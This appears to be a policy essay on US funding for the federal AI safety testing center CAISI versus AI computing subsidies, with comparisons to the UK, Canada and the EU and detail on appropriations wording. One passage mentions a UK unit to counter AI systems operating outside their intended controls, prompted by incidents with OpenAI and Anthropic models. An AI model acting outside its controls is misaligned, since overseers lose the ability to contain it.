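When Congress subsidized chip factories, it expected a shortage of trained workers and set aside $200 million to train more. A shortage of safety researchers would likewise be a reason to start with fellowships and hiring, and perhaps to raise CAISI's budget over several years instead of one, but not to leave the budget unchanged. The shortage is also partly a result of the funding imbalance, since students tend to choose fields that have grants.

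### What legislators believe

Another possibility is that legislators don't take the danger seriously. The best test would be a survey of members of Congress, especially with separate questions about how likely they think a catastrophe is and who should pay to prevent it. Public statements are weaker evidence, because members who worry about AI are the most likely to talk about it.

Some of those statements come from senators with power over the budget. In April 2024 Jerry Moran, who later chaired the subcommittee that funds NIST, joined Mitt Romney, Jack Reed and Angus King in proposing a framework to reduce extreme risks from AI, including biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear attacks. A month later Mike Rounds, a member of the Appropriations Committee, joined three other senators, including Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, in a plan for AI policy that endorsed the security commission's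 $32 billion target for AI research and supported funding the office that became CAISI. Disbelief in the risks among the people in charge can't easily explain the $10 million ceiling, since Moran was one of them and had proposed a way to reduce those risks.

Legislators may instead fund safety less because they expect AI companies to pay for it. That would be reasonable, but it is a stronger argument against funding capability, since companies already spend far more on that. A legislature that wanted companies to cover their own costs would have cut the data center tax exemptions first.

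Congress already makes the nuclear industry pay for most of its own oversight. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked for $892 million for 2027, and the Congressional Research Service estimates that fees from reactor operators and other license holders will cover $756 million of that, about 85 percent. CAISI relies on appropriated money and voluntary agreements. If members thought AI companies should pay for testing, a fee would be the obvious way to do it.

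A more plausible explanation is that legislators prefer rules to research. The framework that Moran signed would have required a license to release the most powerful models, and a license costs taxpayers little compared with a research program. But Congress has not made testing compulsory, so legislators haven't replaced safety spending with regulation. Regulation would also require spending, because an agency that licensed AI models would need staff who could test them. The nuclear regulator's budget is about 33 times the 2027 request for CAISI.

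Doubt about catastrophic risk, or inattention to it, probably explains some of the votes, since most members have said little about the subject. But it doesn't explain the whole pattern, because a member can believe the risk is real and still give priority to funding a local laboratory.

### Whether the imbalance is justified

The imbalance may not be a mistake, though all of these accounts treat it as one. A legislature that spends well puts each extra dollar where it does the most good, which rarely means equal totals. Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge, cost about $600 million. At NIST's rate per person, that would pay about 1,300 people for a year, probably more than CAISI could use. A ratio of 50 to 1 could therefore be right, and a critic of it would have to argue that the next $10 million would do more good in testing than in computing.

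Capability spending has substantial benefits. Supporters expect better medicines, faster science and a stronger military, and the Energy Sciences Coalition argues that the United States must keep up with China's growing research budget. The Office of Science operates 28 large research facilities, and more than 40 Fortune 500 companies use the laboratories' resources. Domestic chip factories may also help with safety, because American inspectors can reach a plant in Arizona more easily than one abroad.

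These benefits justify some capability programs better than others. Basic research, like safety research, is a public good. But a data center earns money for its owner, who would often build it without help. The case for public money is therefore weakest for some of the largest capability subsidies.

Another objection is that safety research speeds up capability. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop it to make AI systems do what people want, and it later helped turn language models into commercial products such as ChatGPT. This is a good reason to choose safety projects carefully and to prefer work such as independent testing or chip monitoring, which does less to improve a model. But it does little to justify the present budget, since anyone worried that safety grants will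 accelerate AI should worry much more about funding intended to do so.

### When cheaper computing makes AI safer

Capability spending could also make AI safer by itself. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a formal model of developers racing to build a powerful system. Each developer buys computing and divides it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (computing for performance)^β

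safety = A × (computing for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive each kind of work is, and α and β measure how quickly it improves with more computing. The important term is θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. "Safety" here means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a value of 9 means a 90 percent chance of avoiding one. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning the race, and a disaster hurts everyone.

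Suppose a subsidy lets a developer double both kinds of computing. Its safety is then multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, the result depends on θ:

- With θ at 0.5, safety rises from 9 to 10.7, and the chance of avoiding a disaster rises from 90 to 91.5 percent.
- With θ at 1.5, safety falls to 7.6, and the chance falls to 88.3 percent.

This example keeps the division of computing fixed. Jensen and colleagues let developers choose it, and found that when developers are alike, cheaper computing makes the race safer only if θ is less than α/β. Nobody has measured these numbers well enough to tell whether that holds for real AI systems. Jensen and colleagues also note that far less research exists on how safety improves with computing than on how performance does.

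In the model, a small subsidy for a single developer can make a disaster more likely, but a large enough one pushes the chance of a disaster toward zero, because rivals can no longer compete and the favored developer can concentrate on safety. This assumes that the prize for winning is fixed. A company that earned more from every improvement would have a reason to keep improving performance. Congress also couldn't put China's developers out of the race by subsidizing an American one. Choosing a careful company wouldn't guarantee safety either, because in the model, subsidizing a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its rivals often makes everyone less safe.

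The model has other limits. Computing is its only input, developers can't enter or leave the race, and the race happens once. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by computer at many chosen values but did not prove them in general.

Even when the model favors cheap computing, it gives no reason to neglect safety research. The model has no term for public research, but one could treat it as raising A, the productivity of safety work. Whatever the value of θ, doubling A in the example raises safety from 9 to 18, which gives a 94.7 percent chance of avoiding a disaster. Developers might respond by spending less on safety, which would make the real gain smaller.

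### Whether safety spending can wait

The remaining defense of the imbalance is that a dollar of safety research may achieve more in a few years, when researchers will understand AI systems better, and that government can build computing capacity in the meantime.

Waiting is a good strategy only if governments will still be able to restrain AI later. Barnett classifies the ways they could lose that ability by how hard each would be to reverse. Society's dependence on AI and the spread of untracked chips would be difficult to reverse, but AI companies' political influence would not. Progress in training methods would be almost impossible to reverse, and it steadily reduces the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would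 take about 400 in five years, which would be much harder for a government to locate.

Barnett concedes that nobody can say in advance where the point of no return is. This makes the warning hard to test, and a skeptical appropriator could fairly object that it would justify almost any request. The warning is a more persuasive argument for cheap measures than for expensive ones, and CAISI's full $84 million would be about 1 percent of what the House committee proposed for the Office of Science.

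## Comparing the United States with other legislatures

Britain already spends about what the Institute for Progress thinks CAISI needs. The country's science and technology department, DSIT (2026), plans to spend £60 million on the AI Security Institute in the financial year that began in April 2026. That is roughly $80 million, or eight times CAISI's maximum funding for 2026. Since Britain can fund its institute at this level, the American gap may be partly due to how Congress works.

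### What a comparison can test

In Britain only ministers can propose spending, so members of Parliament have no earmarks. Members of the House of Commons can vote to cut a department's budget but not to raise it. They last cut one in 1919, when they refused to pay for a second bathroom for the Lord Chancellor. Canada's constitution has had a similar rule since 1867.

If local projects cause the funding gap between AI capability and safety, the gap should be much smaller in these two countries. If it is just as large there, it must have other causes. The test is imperfect, because cabinet control removes members' earmarks but not ministers' interest in winning seats. In *The Pork Barrel Politics of the Towns Fund* (2021), Chris Hanretty found that British ministers choosing towns for a regeneration fund had favored marginal seats held by their own party.

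The narrow and broad counts of safety funding use the same categories as the American counts, with each country's testing office replacing CAISI. Neither count includes the cost of enforcing rules.

### Britain

Parliament votes on spending totals for the whole of DSIT, including £15.2 billion of capital spending, and not on the institute's budget. The institute's £60 million appears only in a table of research plans, which DSIT provides as background and says is not "a firm spending commitment". Ministers can therefore change the figure during the year. The British institute has more money than CAISI, but its funding is no better protected by law.

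Ministers have already cut the institute's budget by 13 percent from the year before, to £60 million, and DSIT (2025) planned the same amount for every year to 2029–30, enough "to maintain current operations". Over the same period, the AI budget of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, will rise from £143 million to £397 million a year, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas*. On those plans, UKRI's AI funding would grow from 2.4 times the institute's to 6.6 times. In the United States, NSF's requested AI research funding is about 52 times CAISI's maximum funding.

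The UK is investing more in public computing than in the institute. UKRI puts the investment at up to £2 billion, including £1 billion to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030 and up to £750 million for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh. Spread over five years, that is up to £400 million a year, or about seven times the institute's annual budget. The ratio is similar in the government's 2025 spending review. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported £2 billion for the government's AI action plan, including £240 million for the institute.

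The main addition in the broad count is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program to find mathematical guarantees of safety, run by the government's agency for high-risk research. It adds about £15 million a year, which brings the total to £75 million and lowers the computing ratio to about 5 to 1.

The institute's grants for outside researchers are much smaller than its own budget. Its alignment fund began with about £15 million, some of it from companies, charities and the Canadian government. The UK government says a separate Challenge Fund offered £5 million for research on AI misuse and protecting critical systems. The two funds together equal about a fiftieth of the money for the AI Research Resource. Adding them to the £60 million would count some money twice.

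The British government has also named five AI Growth Zones, where data centers get faster grid connections, easier planning permission and, in some places, cheaper electricity. A UK government policy paper estimates that its measures could save a single 500-megawatt data center up to £80 million a year on electricity, more than the institute's annual budget. The ledger leaves this saving out of British capability spending because it is unclear how much of it would be public money.

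In the UK, ministers rather than individual members claim the credit for these projects, none of which needed an earmark. In a statement to Parliament, the government promised 3,450 jobs from the zone in North Wales and an initial £5 million per site for local communities. It announced the Edinburgh supercomputer in a press release titled *Scotland to host UK’s national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment*.

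This changed in October 2026, when the chancellor, John Healey, presented a budget with a large AI security package. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute, twice the £60 million added to a fund that invests in British AI companies. The announcement gives no period for the £120 million. Spending it all in one year would triple the institute's budget to £180 million, while spreading it evenly over three years would raise the budget to £100 million a year.

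*Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reported that the package also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls. What happened at Hugging Face in July closely matches that description. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the new money to growing concern after security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. Nothing published shows that the incidents caused the increase, but Britain announced new money within about three months of them, while Congress was still relying on stopgap funding.

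Much of the rest of the package is mixed, including £165 million for biosecurity and £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield", both of which would use AI to defend against attacks. The emphasis on rogue agents and hacking fits the American pattern after Hurricane Katrina.

### Canada

Canada has similar budget rules to Britain but a much larger gap between capability and safety funding. In April 2024 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau promised C$2 billion for AI computing and C$50 million for a new AI safety institute, The Logic reported. Both sums were for five years, and the computing sum was 40 times larger.

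The OECD's *AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program (AI SCIP)* (2026) lists C$705 million for a public supercomputer, up to C$700 million for private data centers and C$200 million for expanding existing public machines. According to the law firm Torys (2026), the government is now offering up to C$890 million over seven years to design, build and run the supercomputer, or about C$127 million a year, compared with C$10 million for the safety institute. The increase from C$705 million probably reflects later money, since the Government of Canada's *Canada launches national initiative to build large-scale AI supercomputing capacity* (2026) credits both the 2024 and 2025 budgets.

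The institute got another C$50 million in June 2026, when the government published its "AI for All" strategy. Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures* reported that the money would pay for work on emerging risks, technical research and published evaluations of models. If this sum also runs for five years, the institute's budget will double to C$20 million a year. But the same strategy included more than C$2.3 billion for training, adoption and startups, according to CFA's *Ottawa's AI strategy includes more than $2.3-billion for training, adoption and startups*. If both sums cover the same period, the ratio of this spending to the institute's funding is 46 to 1, slightly worse than in 2024.

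Two opposition parties attacked the strategy partly for neglecting safety. Melissa Lantsman, a Conservative, said Canadians expected "real answers on safety", and Avi Lewis, who leads the New Democrats, called the strategy "light on the right guardrails". Neither could move an amendment to give the institute more money. In Congress, a single well-placed appropriator could move such an amendment. Cabinet control stops members from adding safety projects as well as local ones.

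The Canadian case is therefore evidence against local earmarks being the main cause of the imbalance. Budget rules also can't explain the size of Britain's institute, since Canada has nearly the same rules.

### The European Union

The EU is a poor test of what happens without district politics, because member governments bargain hard over how much of the EU budget is spent in their own countries, much as members of Congress do for their districts. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes the yearly budget. Member governments and the European Parliament can both amend it, within ceilings that the governments agree on for seven years at a time.

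The largest AI item is a plan for gigafactories, very large computing centers for training and running AI models. In July 2026 the EU invited bids for up to seven of them. Up to €10 billion would come from EU and national money, and at least €20 billion is expected from private investors (ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026)). Up to four could get as much as €500 million each from the EU, and three larger ones up to €1 billion each, according to eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories*. So the EU's own share is at most €5 billion. The 2023 Chips Act put €3.3 billion of EU money into semiconductors, though only some of those chips are for AI.

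European cities and towns compete for gigafactories as American states do for chip plants. The European Commission says an informal call drew 77 proposals covering 60 sites in 16 countries. It has encouraged governments to add money from the EU's cohesion funds, which are meant for poorer regions. Bidders include Vienna, Prague and the small Spanish town of Móra la Nova, according to the Good Lobby, a campaign group. Eighteen countries have joined the scheme, so if each winner is in a different country, at least 11 of them will host nothing.

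Safety spending is much harder to count. The EU's AI Office is part of the Commission, which pays for it through staff budgets and a general digital program, so its cost doesn't appear as a separate line. The office is also mainly a regulator. ITPro's *The EU just launched a bold new initiative* described its job as coordinating AI policy and supervising and enforcing the AI Act. Some of its spending still belongs in the narrow count because it pays for safety testing. In 2025 the office offered about €9 million for outside experts to help it assess risks from general-purpose models, including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

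The EU's research program, Horizon Europe, also funds work on trustworthy AI, but there is no total for the part that concerns safety. To match Canada's 40 to 1 ratio of capability to safety funding, the EU would need to spend €125 million on safety over the same period as its €5 billion for gigafactories. Matching Britain's 7 to 1 ratio would take about €750 million. Horizon's calls might reach the lower figure if safety is defined broadly. On a narrow definition, €125 million is about 14 times the one tender whose size is known.

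The EU has mostly chosen to control AI risks through law, which costs the public budget little. But Open Future's *From Frameworks to Factories* (2026), a study of public AI funding, finds that money and industrial policy increasingly shape the EU's approach. The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules* reported another €1 billion of funding calls to help companies and public bodies adopt AI.

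| | Public computing, per year | Narrow safety, per year | Broad safety, per year | Computing to safety, narrow / broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United Kingdom** | £400 million | £60 million | About £75 million | 7 to 1 / 5 to 1 |
| **Canada** | C$400 million | C$10 million | No separate total | 40 to 1 / unknown |
| **European Union** | Up to €1 billion | No annual total | No annual total | Unknown |
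| **United States** | $1,146 million | $10 million | $55 million | 115 to 1 / 21 to 1 |

The British and EU computing figures assume that the money is spread over five years. The British safety figures leave out October's £120 million, and the Canadian figure leaves out June's C$50 million. The American computing figure combines the Energy Department's advanced computing program with the shared academic resource. The Energy Department's supercomputers, like the Edinburgh machine, are used for a lot of science unrelated to AI, so the ratios are only approximate.

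### Why Britain funds its institute more

The best-documented reason Britain gave its AI safety institute more money than the United States did is a decision by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. In April 2023 he announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. A British prime minister with a majority does not have to wait for the legislature to agree to funding in the way a president does. The American institute was announced the same week as the British one, but the White House could only open the office. Congress had to fund it, and the following March allowed it up to $10 million.

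This explains how Sunak could do it, but not why he wanted to. Trudeau had the same power a year later and gave Canada's institute a fortieth of what he gave computing. Sunak's motives are a matter of conjecture, as are the reasons the Labour government elected in 2024 kept the institute.

Sunak announced the £100 million in April 2023, two months before he announced the AI Safety Summit, so the summit can't explain the original sum, though people often credit it. It may have helped turn a temporary taskforce into a lasting institute. The institute launched at the summit, held at Bletchley Park that November, and the government promised then to continue the taskforce's funding for the rest of the decade if the institute could show that it still needed the money. Hosting a summit also isn't enough to produce this kind of funding. France hosted one in 2025 and built its own institute out of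 existing public bodies.

Staffing rules are another common explanation. The institute pays technical staff an allowance on top of normal civil service salaries, and its advertisements have offered senior researchers up to about £145,000. By 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to DSIT's annual report (2026). The allowance's effect on the budget is conjecture. It probably helps the institute spend its money well, but ministers had promised the first £100 million before the taskforce hired anyone. The pay is also less exceptional than it sounds, since £145,000 is close to the ceiling on the general US federal pay scale at current exchange rates. It is more competitive in London, where AI companies generally pay less than in San Francisco.

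Britain may spend more because it has few frontier AI companies of its own, but this is conjecture. One possible reason is that fewer companies are there to object to the spending, although some American developers have asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget. A more plausible reason is that testing gives a country without large AI companies some influence over those abroad. Britain's institute has access agreements with the main frontier developers, so this strategy may have worked. But Canada has even less of a frontier industry and funds its institute far less. Britain also doesn't fit the description neatly, because Google DeepMind, though owned by an American company, has its headquarters in London.

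### Errors in published comparisons

The most common mistake is comparing a multi-year pledge with an annual budget. Britain's £240 million is about 32 times CAISI's $10 million annual budget, but it covers four years, so the annual ratio is about 8 to 1. An advocacy group's ranking of institutes, the Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024), placed the United States last by total announced funding but acknowledged that it would be "middling at best" on an annual basis. The annual ranking was itself partly guesswork, because the EU hadn't said how long its initial budget would last, so the group assumed five years.

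Totals can also overlap. The £1 billion for Britain's AI Research Resource is part of both the £2 billion action plan and the £2 billion computing program, so adding the two totals counts it twice.

Another mistake is to ignore the size of each country's AI industry. Stanford's AI Index put private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $4.5 billion in Britain. The British institute's budget is eight times CAISI's in dollars, about 40 times per resident, and nearly 200 times per dollar of private investment. The right measure depends on what the money is for. The plain dollar figure is the fairest for testing, because the two offices test many of the same models and a test costs about the same in London as in Maryland. Budget per dollar of private investment is better for judging how seriously a country takes the risks its own companies create, and it makes the American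 budget look much worse.

Industry size also matters for capability spending. The Decoder reported that American technology companies plan to spend about 20 times the €30 billion that Europe hopes to raise for gigafactories. European governments that pay for computing are partly making up for a lack of private investment, while the United States adds public money to an industry that already has plenty of private money.

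Comparisons also go wrong when they count spending on regulators as spending on research. The Center for AI Policy's ranking treated the EU's AI Office as a safety institute, though much of the office's staff writes guidance and enforces the law. Canada's 2024 package included C$5.1 million for an AI and Data Commissioner's office, and Evertiq listed that sum next to the C$50 million for the safety institute. Adding the two sums would count the commissioner's office as safety spending, even though the bill it was supposed to enforce died in January 2025.

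## Getting a safety line into a budget and keeping it there

Unlike its British counterpart, CAISI started with no money of its own. The White House announced it in November 2023, a month into fiscal 2024, and Congress had not budgeted for it, so NIST had to open it with existing funds. CAISI has had a share of NIST's budget since then, but that share is small and weakly protected.

### CAISI's budget, year by year

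| Fiscal year | What happened | Amount for CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | The office did not exist | None |
| 2024 | NIST opened it with existing funds; Congress gave it a first allotment in March 2024 | Up to $10 million |
| 2025 | A stopgap law covered the whole year | No new figure |
| 2026 | The Senate committee proposed $6 million; the final agreement allowed more | Up to $10 million |
| 2027, request | The president asked for an increase | $28 million |
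| 2027, House committee | The committee approved a bill in May | A share of $725.4 million for NIST's laboratories |
| 2027, Senate draft | The committee released a draft in November | A share of $1.1 billion for NIST |
| 2027, stopgap law | Funding continues to December 11 | Roughly the 2026 rate |

The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* notes that the 2025 stopgap kept most accounts in the bill at their 2024 levels. CAISI's funding ceiling has therefore stayed at $10 million since March 2024, while developers have released several generations of frontier models.

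The requested increase would come at the expense of other NIST programs. Gates and Szakal show that the request would cut NIST's laboratory funding from $843.9 million to $729.2 million while raising its AI funding by $17 million, so the other programs would lose about $132 million. Under the House committee's total, giving CAISI its full $28 million would leave them with 16 percent less than in 2026. The staff and supporters of those programs would have good reason to object.

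### Why the figures are $10 million and $11 million

The $10 million comes from the explanatory statement, the report language for the 2026 act. According to Federal Budget IQ, the statement includes up to $10 million "to expand on NIST's AI efforts" through CAISI. Gates and Szakal put CAISI's 2026 budget at $11 million and don't explain the difference.

The most likely explanation is that the $10 million limit applies only to the expansion, and that NIST also pays for part of the center from its existing AI budget. NIST's AI total also has a $1 million gap, between the $55 million minimum and the $56 million listed as enacted. This may well be the same $1 million, since NIST can spend more than the minimum. Rounding is less likely, since the slides give figures to the nearest $100,000.

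Congress allowed $10 million, and NIST planned to spend $11 million. Any calculation of the 2027 increase should start from $11 million, because the $28 million figure also comes from NIST's count.

### The agency's request

Agencies start work on a budget request long before the money arrives. In June 2026, more than 15 months before fiscal year 2028 begins, Gates and Szakal told NIST's advisers that the 2028 request was the next task. An outside group that wants NIST to ask for a program therefore has to persuade officials at NIST and the Commerce Department well over a year ahead. After the president's budget comes out, agency officials are expected to defend it, so NIST could not publicly ask Congress for the $84 million that the Institute for Progress thinks CAISI needs.

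An agency can name a program in its budget request or fold it into a larger total. Naming it matters even if Congress ignores the request because, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee, an agency that wants to move money must measure the change against the committee's directions or, where there are none, against the purposes in the administration's request. If the final 2027 agreement did not mention CAISI, changes to its funding would be measured against NIST's own justification, which is written mostly in terms of competition with other countries.

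### Member requests

Each spring, members of Congress tell the appropriations subcommittees which programs they want funded. The most useful requests specify the account and the amount and include a sentence of report language that committee staff can copy. The 2026 letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies specified no amount and reached the House committee only weeks before the committee approved its bill. A group that wants to influence funding levels should approach members' offices in winter.

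A member can also request an earmark. Congress currently restricts earmarks to nonprofit recipients whose work fits the agency's mission, according to Federal Budget IQ, which rules out CAISI, but a university laboratory that tests AI systems could qualify. NIST's research account already includes hundreds of millions of dollars in earmarks, so $2 million for independent testing would be an ordinary request, and the member who sponsored it could take credit at home.

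But the money would last only a year and would go to one institution, whether or not it was the best place for the research. That makes earmarks a poor way to run a national program, though they are a reasonable way to start a laboratory.

### Report language and bill text

Congress weakened the wording of CAISI's funding as it raised the sum. In July 2025 the Senate Appropriations Committee wrote that it "provides" $6 million for the center. It directed NIST to prioritize testing for capabilities that could cause "large-scale catastrophic harm", and encouraged the agency to prepare to test the most capable models before release. The final agreement raised the figure to $10 million but put "up to" in front of it. Spending $5 million on the center would therefore have complied with the final agreement but fallen short of the Senate committee's wording.

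The 2026 act, as printed in the Congressional Record, contains several stronger forms of wording, some of them in NIST's own accounts.

| Form | Example for fiscal 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum in the act | $175 million for the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a NIST program | The agency must use the money for that program |
| Minimum in the act | "Not less than" $16.4 million to enforce trade rules against China | The agency may spend more but not less |
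| Table that the act makes binding | About $4.9 billion for the weather and oceans agency | Sums in the explanatory statement become law |
| Minimum in report language | $55 million for NIST's AI work | The committees expect it, but courts generally won't enforce it |
| Maximum in report language | $10 million for CAISI | The agency may spend less |

The manufacturing program, which advises small and medium-sized manufacturers, shows how a line in the act can help protect funding. The president asked for no money for it in 2027, but the House committee kept all $175 million. The wording wasn't the only reason, because the program has centers around the country whose clients can call their representatives. But the line made the sum easy to defend, since everyone could see what the president wanted to remove. The minimum for trade enforcement has also lasted, and the Senate's 2027 draft repeats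 the exact amount.

A clause for CAISI could be equally short: "of which not less than $28,000,000 shall be for testing advanced AI systems for severe risks." This wording names the task instead of the office because the administration has renamed the office twice and the bills to authorize it use two other names. Opponents can find a separate line and strike it with one amendment. For a program as small as CAISI, that risk seems worth taking, because a share of a larger account can shrink without anyone in Congress voting on it.

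A dollar amount has some force even in report language. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* treats any item with a dollar amount as a separate program under the rules on moving funds. Under the bill that funds CAISI, agencies may not cut a listed program or move its money without the committees' prior approval, according to Federal Budget IQ. But presidents have tended to treat such clauses as requiring only notice since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one chamber of Congress overrule the executive.

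### A civilian or a defense bill

The bill that funds CAISI has a fixed total. The House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies* puts the House version at $80 billion, 1.5 percent less than in 2026. The defense bill is more than ten times as large, so $28 million would hardly be noticeable in it.

Money in the defense bill goes to the Pentagon, however, so CAISI would benefit only if the Pentagon paid NIST for tests. The Pentagon could instead build its own testing program, which would concentrate on the systems the military uses and would probably classify many of its findings. DARPA could plausibly run research on controlling AI systems, since the AI Action Plan already gives it the lead on that work, but a civilian agency that is expected to publish its results should test the commercial models the public uses.

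The annual defense authorization bill could establish CAISI in law, but it would not provide the money.

### What the authorization bills would do

The House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, is the furthest along. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 in June. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in total. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that level "insufficient" and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favored a higher figure but wanted to settle it later to avoid endangering the bill.

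The $20 million is less than the president requested for 2027. If Congress passed the bill unchanged, an appropriator who wanted to limit CAISI's funding could cite the new law. House rules also allow a member to object to an appropriation that exceeds its authorization, though the House usually waives those rules. Congress also wouldn't have to provide the full $20 million. After the CHIPS and Science Act, NSF received about 60 percent of its authorized funding. At that rate, CAISI would get $12 million, barely more than it has now.

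The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* went to the Commerce Committee in February. Its sponsors are Republicans Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn and Democrats Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper. It would give the center 17 functions. One is to examine safeguards against using AI to develop chemical, biological or nuclear threats, but others include listing high-priority occupations for training and finding ways to use AI against fraud. $10 million spread evenly would provide less than $600,000 for each function. An agency with so many duties can easily spend a safety budget on other things and still obey the law.

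Neither bill would let CAISI compel a developer to hand over a model. The Senate bill relies on "publicly available or voluntarily provided information", and the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* describes voluntary collaboration with industry. The House bill would also cap the number of "critical technical experts" the center could hire. Obernolte proposed removing the cap but withdrew that amendment too.

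A larger package, the U.S. House's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, combines a section on CAISI with rules for frontier models. It is a discussion draft from Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, and Roll Call reported that it would also override many state AI laws. The package could attract support from developers who want a single federal law, but it would tie CAISI, a testing office few people oppose, to one of the most bitter arguments in AI policy. A separate bill is safer for someone who mainly wants CAISI to last.

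All of these proposals will expire if Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends on January 3, 2027. The next Congress could reintroduce them. The unanimous committee vote is a good sign, but the members were only authorizing an office and didn't have to take $20 million from another one to fund it.

An authorization could still require CAISI to publish its results, give the director a fixed term, and make the center harder to abolish, all of which a yearly spending bill does badly. A June draft from the House Science Committee (2026) would also let the Commerce secretary study making the center a separate agency within the department and recommend its funding.

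### The final agreement and the spending plan

House and Senate appropriators set the sum when they negotiate the final bill, and most members see the result only shortly before they vote. For 2026, the committees released the text on January 5, and the House passed it three days later. Advocates therefore have their last useful chance to influence the bill before the release, while staff are still choosing between the House's and the Senate's wording.

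The 2027 bill has not reached that stage. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), released in November, is marked as a draft "in preparation for markup", meaning the committee had not yet voted on it. Any CAISI figure would be in the NIST passage of the accompanying explanatory statement, since the committee's short summary gives only NIST's total.

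The export-control bureau, funded in the same bill, is in a stronger position. The House committee gave it the full $450 million the president requested, $215 million more than in 2026, but gave NIST's laboratories slightly less than requested.

Once the bill is law, NIST sets the amount CAISI will get under an "up to" clause in its spending plan. The Senate committee responded to agencies' inadequate 2025 plans by proposing to restrict their authority to transfer funds, which would do little for a program whose money is late. A minimum in the act would make the plan less important, because NIST could not go below it.

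### How a funded line can still fail

People often mistake a spending ceiling for a guaranteed amount. News reports describe CAISI as having $10 million a year, and supporters count the whole sum as a victory, though NIST may spend less. The ceiling also tends to become the starting point for the next year's negotiation, which may be why it has not changed since 2024.

A stopgap law causes a different problem by delaying increases. The current one runs to December 11, and the U.S. House's *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), a draft dated December 8, would extend it to March 19, 2027. The draft includes full-year bills for veterans and for Congress's own operations, but not for Commerce, Justice and science. If the draft passes, CAISI will get $5.1 million for 170 days at about the 2026 rate, instead of the $13 million it would have had at the requested rate. If Congress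 then approved the full $28 million in March, the center would have about six months to commit the remaining $23 million, much of it for people it hadn't been allowed to start hiring.

NIST's research money doesn't expire, so the center could carry some of it into the next year. The center therefore doesn't have to rush to spend it before the fiscal year ends in September, but an administration also has no deadline for spending it.

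Congress can make exceptions in a stopgap spending bill. The December draft includes $21.3 billion for submarines and smaller provisions, such as $78 million for rural housing vouchers. One sentence could let CAISI spend at the requested rate. This may be the easiest budget request a safety group could make, but it would have to reach appropriators before they finish the bill.

An agency can also move money to other work. For a $10 million program, the rules require notice only of shifts above $500,000, so NIST could move up to $500,000 out of CAISI without giving notice. It could also argue that spending less than the ceiling isn't a shift.

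Delaying appropriated money can have the same effect as cutting it. *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, from the Stand Up for Science Foundation, which lobbies for research funding, describes growing concern in Congress that agencies are holding back or redirecting appropriated money. The Senate's draft bills for fiscal 2027 include stronger reporting requirements in response. These help Congress find out about a delay, but someone still has to act to end it.

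Vacancies can leave a fully funded program unable to do its work. In April 2026 the administration hired a director for CAISI and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Collins (2026) reported in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* that nobody gave a reason. The head of NIST has since also served as CAISI's acting director. If Congress funded the new positions in the 2027 request and ten of them stayed empty, about $4.7 million would go unspent. An acting director who also runs all of NIST is unlikely to spend much time defending one small part of its budget.

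### Staff who answer to the White House

On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. On November 8, the Associated Press wrote, in a story carried by ABC News, that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The stories may describe two stages of the same plan.

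The exact arrangement is uncertain because the Associated Press relied on two former officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House didn't answer the agency's specific questions. Critics told the AP that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, and tables of safety spending would then show progress even though the center had less control over its findings.

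The Associated Press also reported that the center had stopped publishing its research, though NIST's website still lists some newer drafts. The loss of its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed is more serious. The AP contrasted this with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets standards.

In its 2025 report, the Senate committee directed NIST to publish regular unclassified assessments, but only in the passage on foreign AI models. The passages on testing for catastrophic harm and on evaluating models in general included no such requirement, so NIST could withhold results for American models without disobeying the committee. CAISI's published assessments of named models have all been of Chinese models, though the report's wording may not be the reason.

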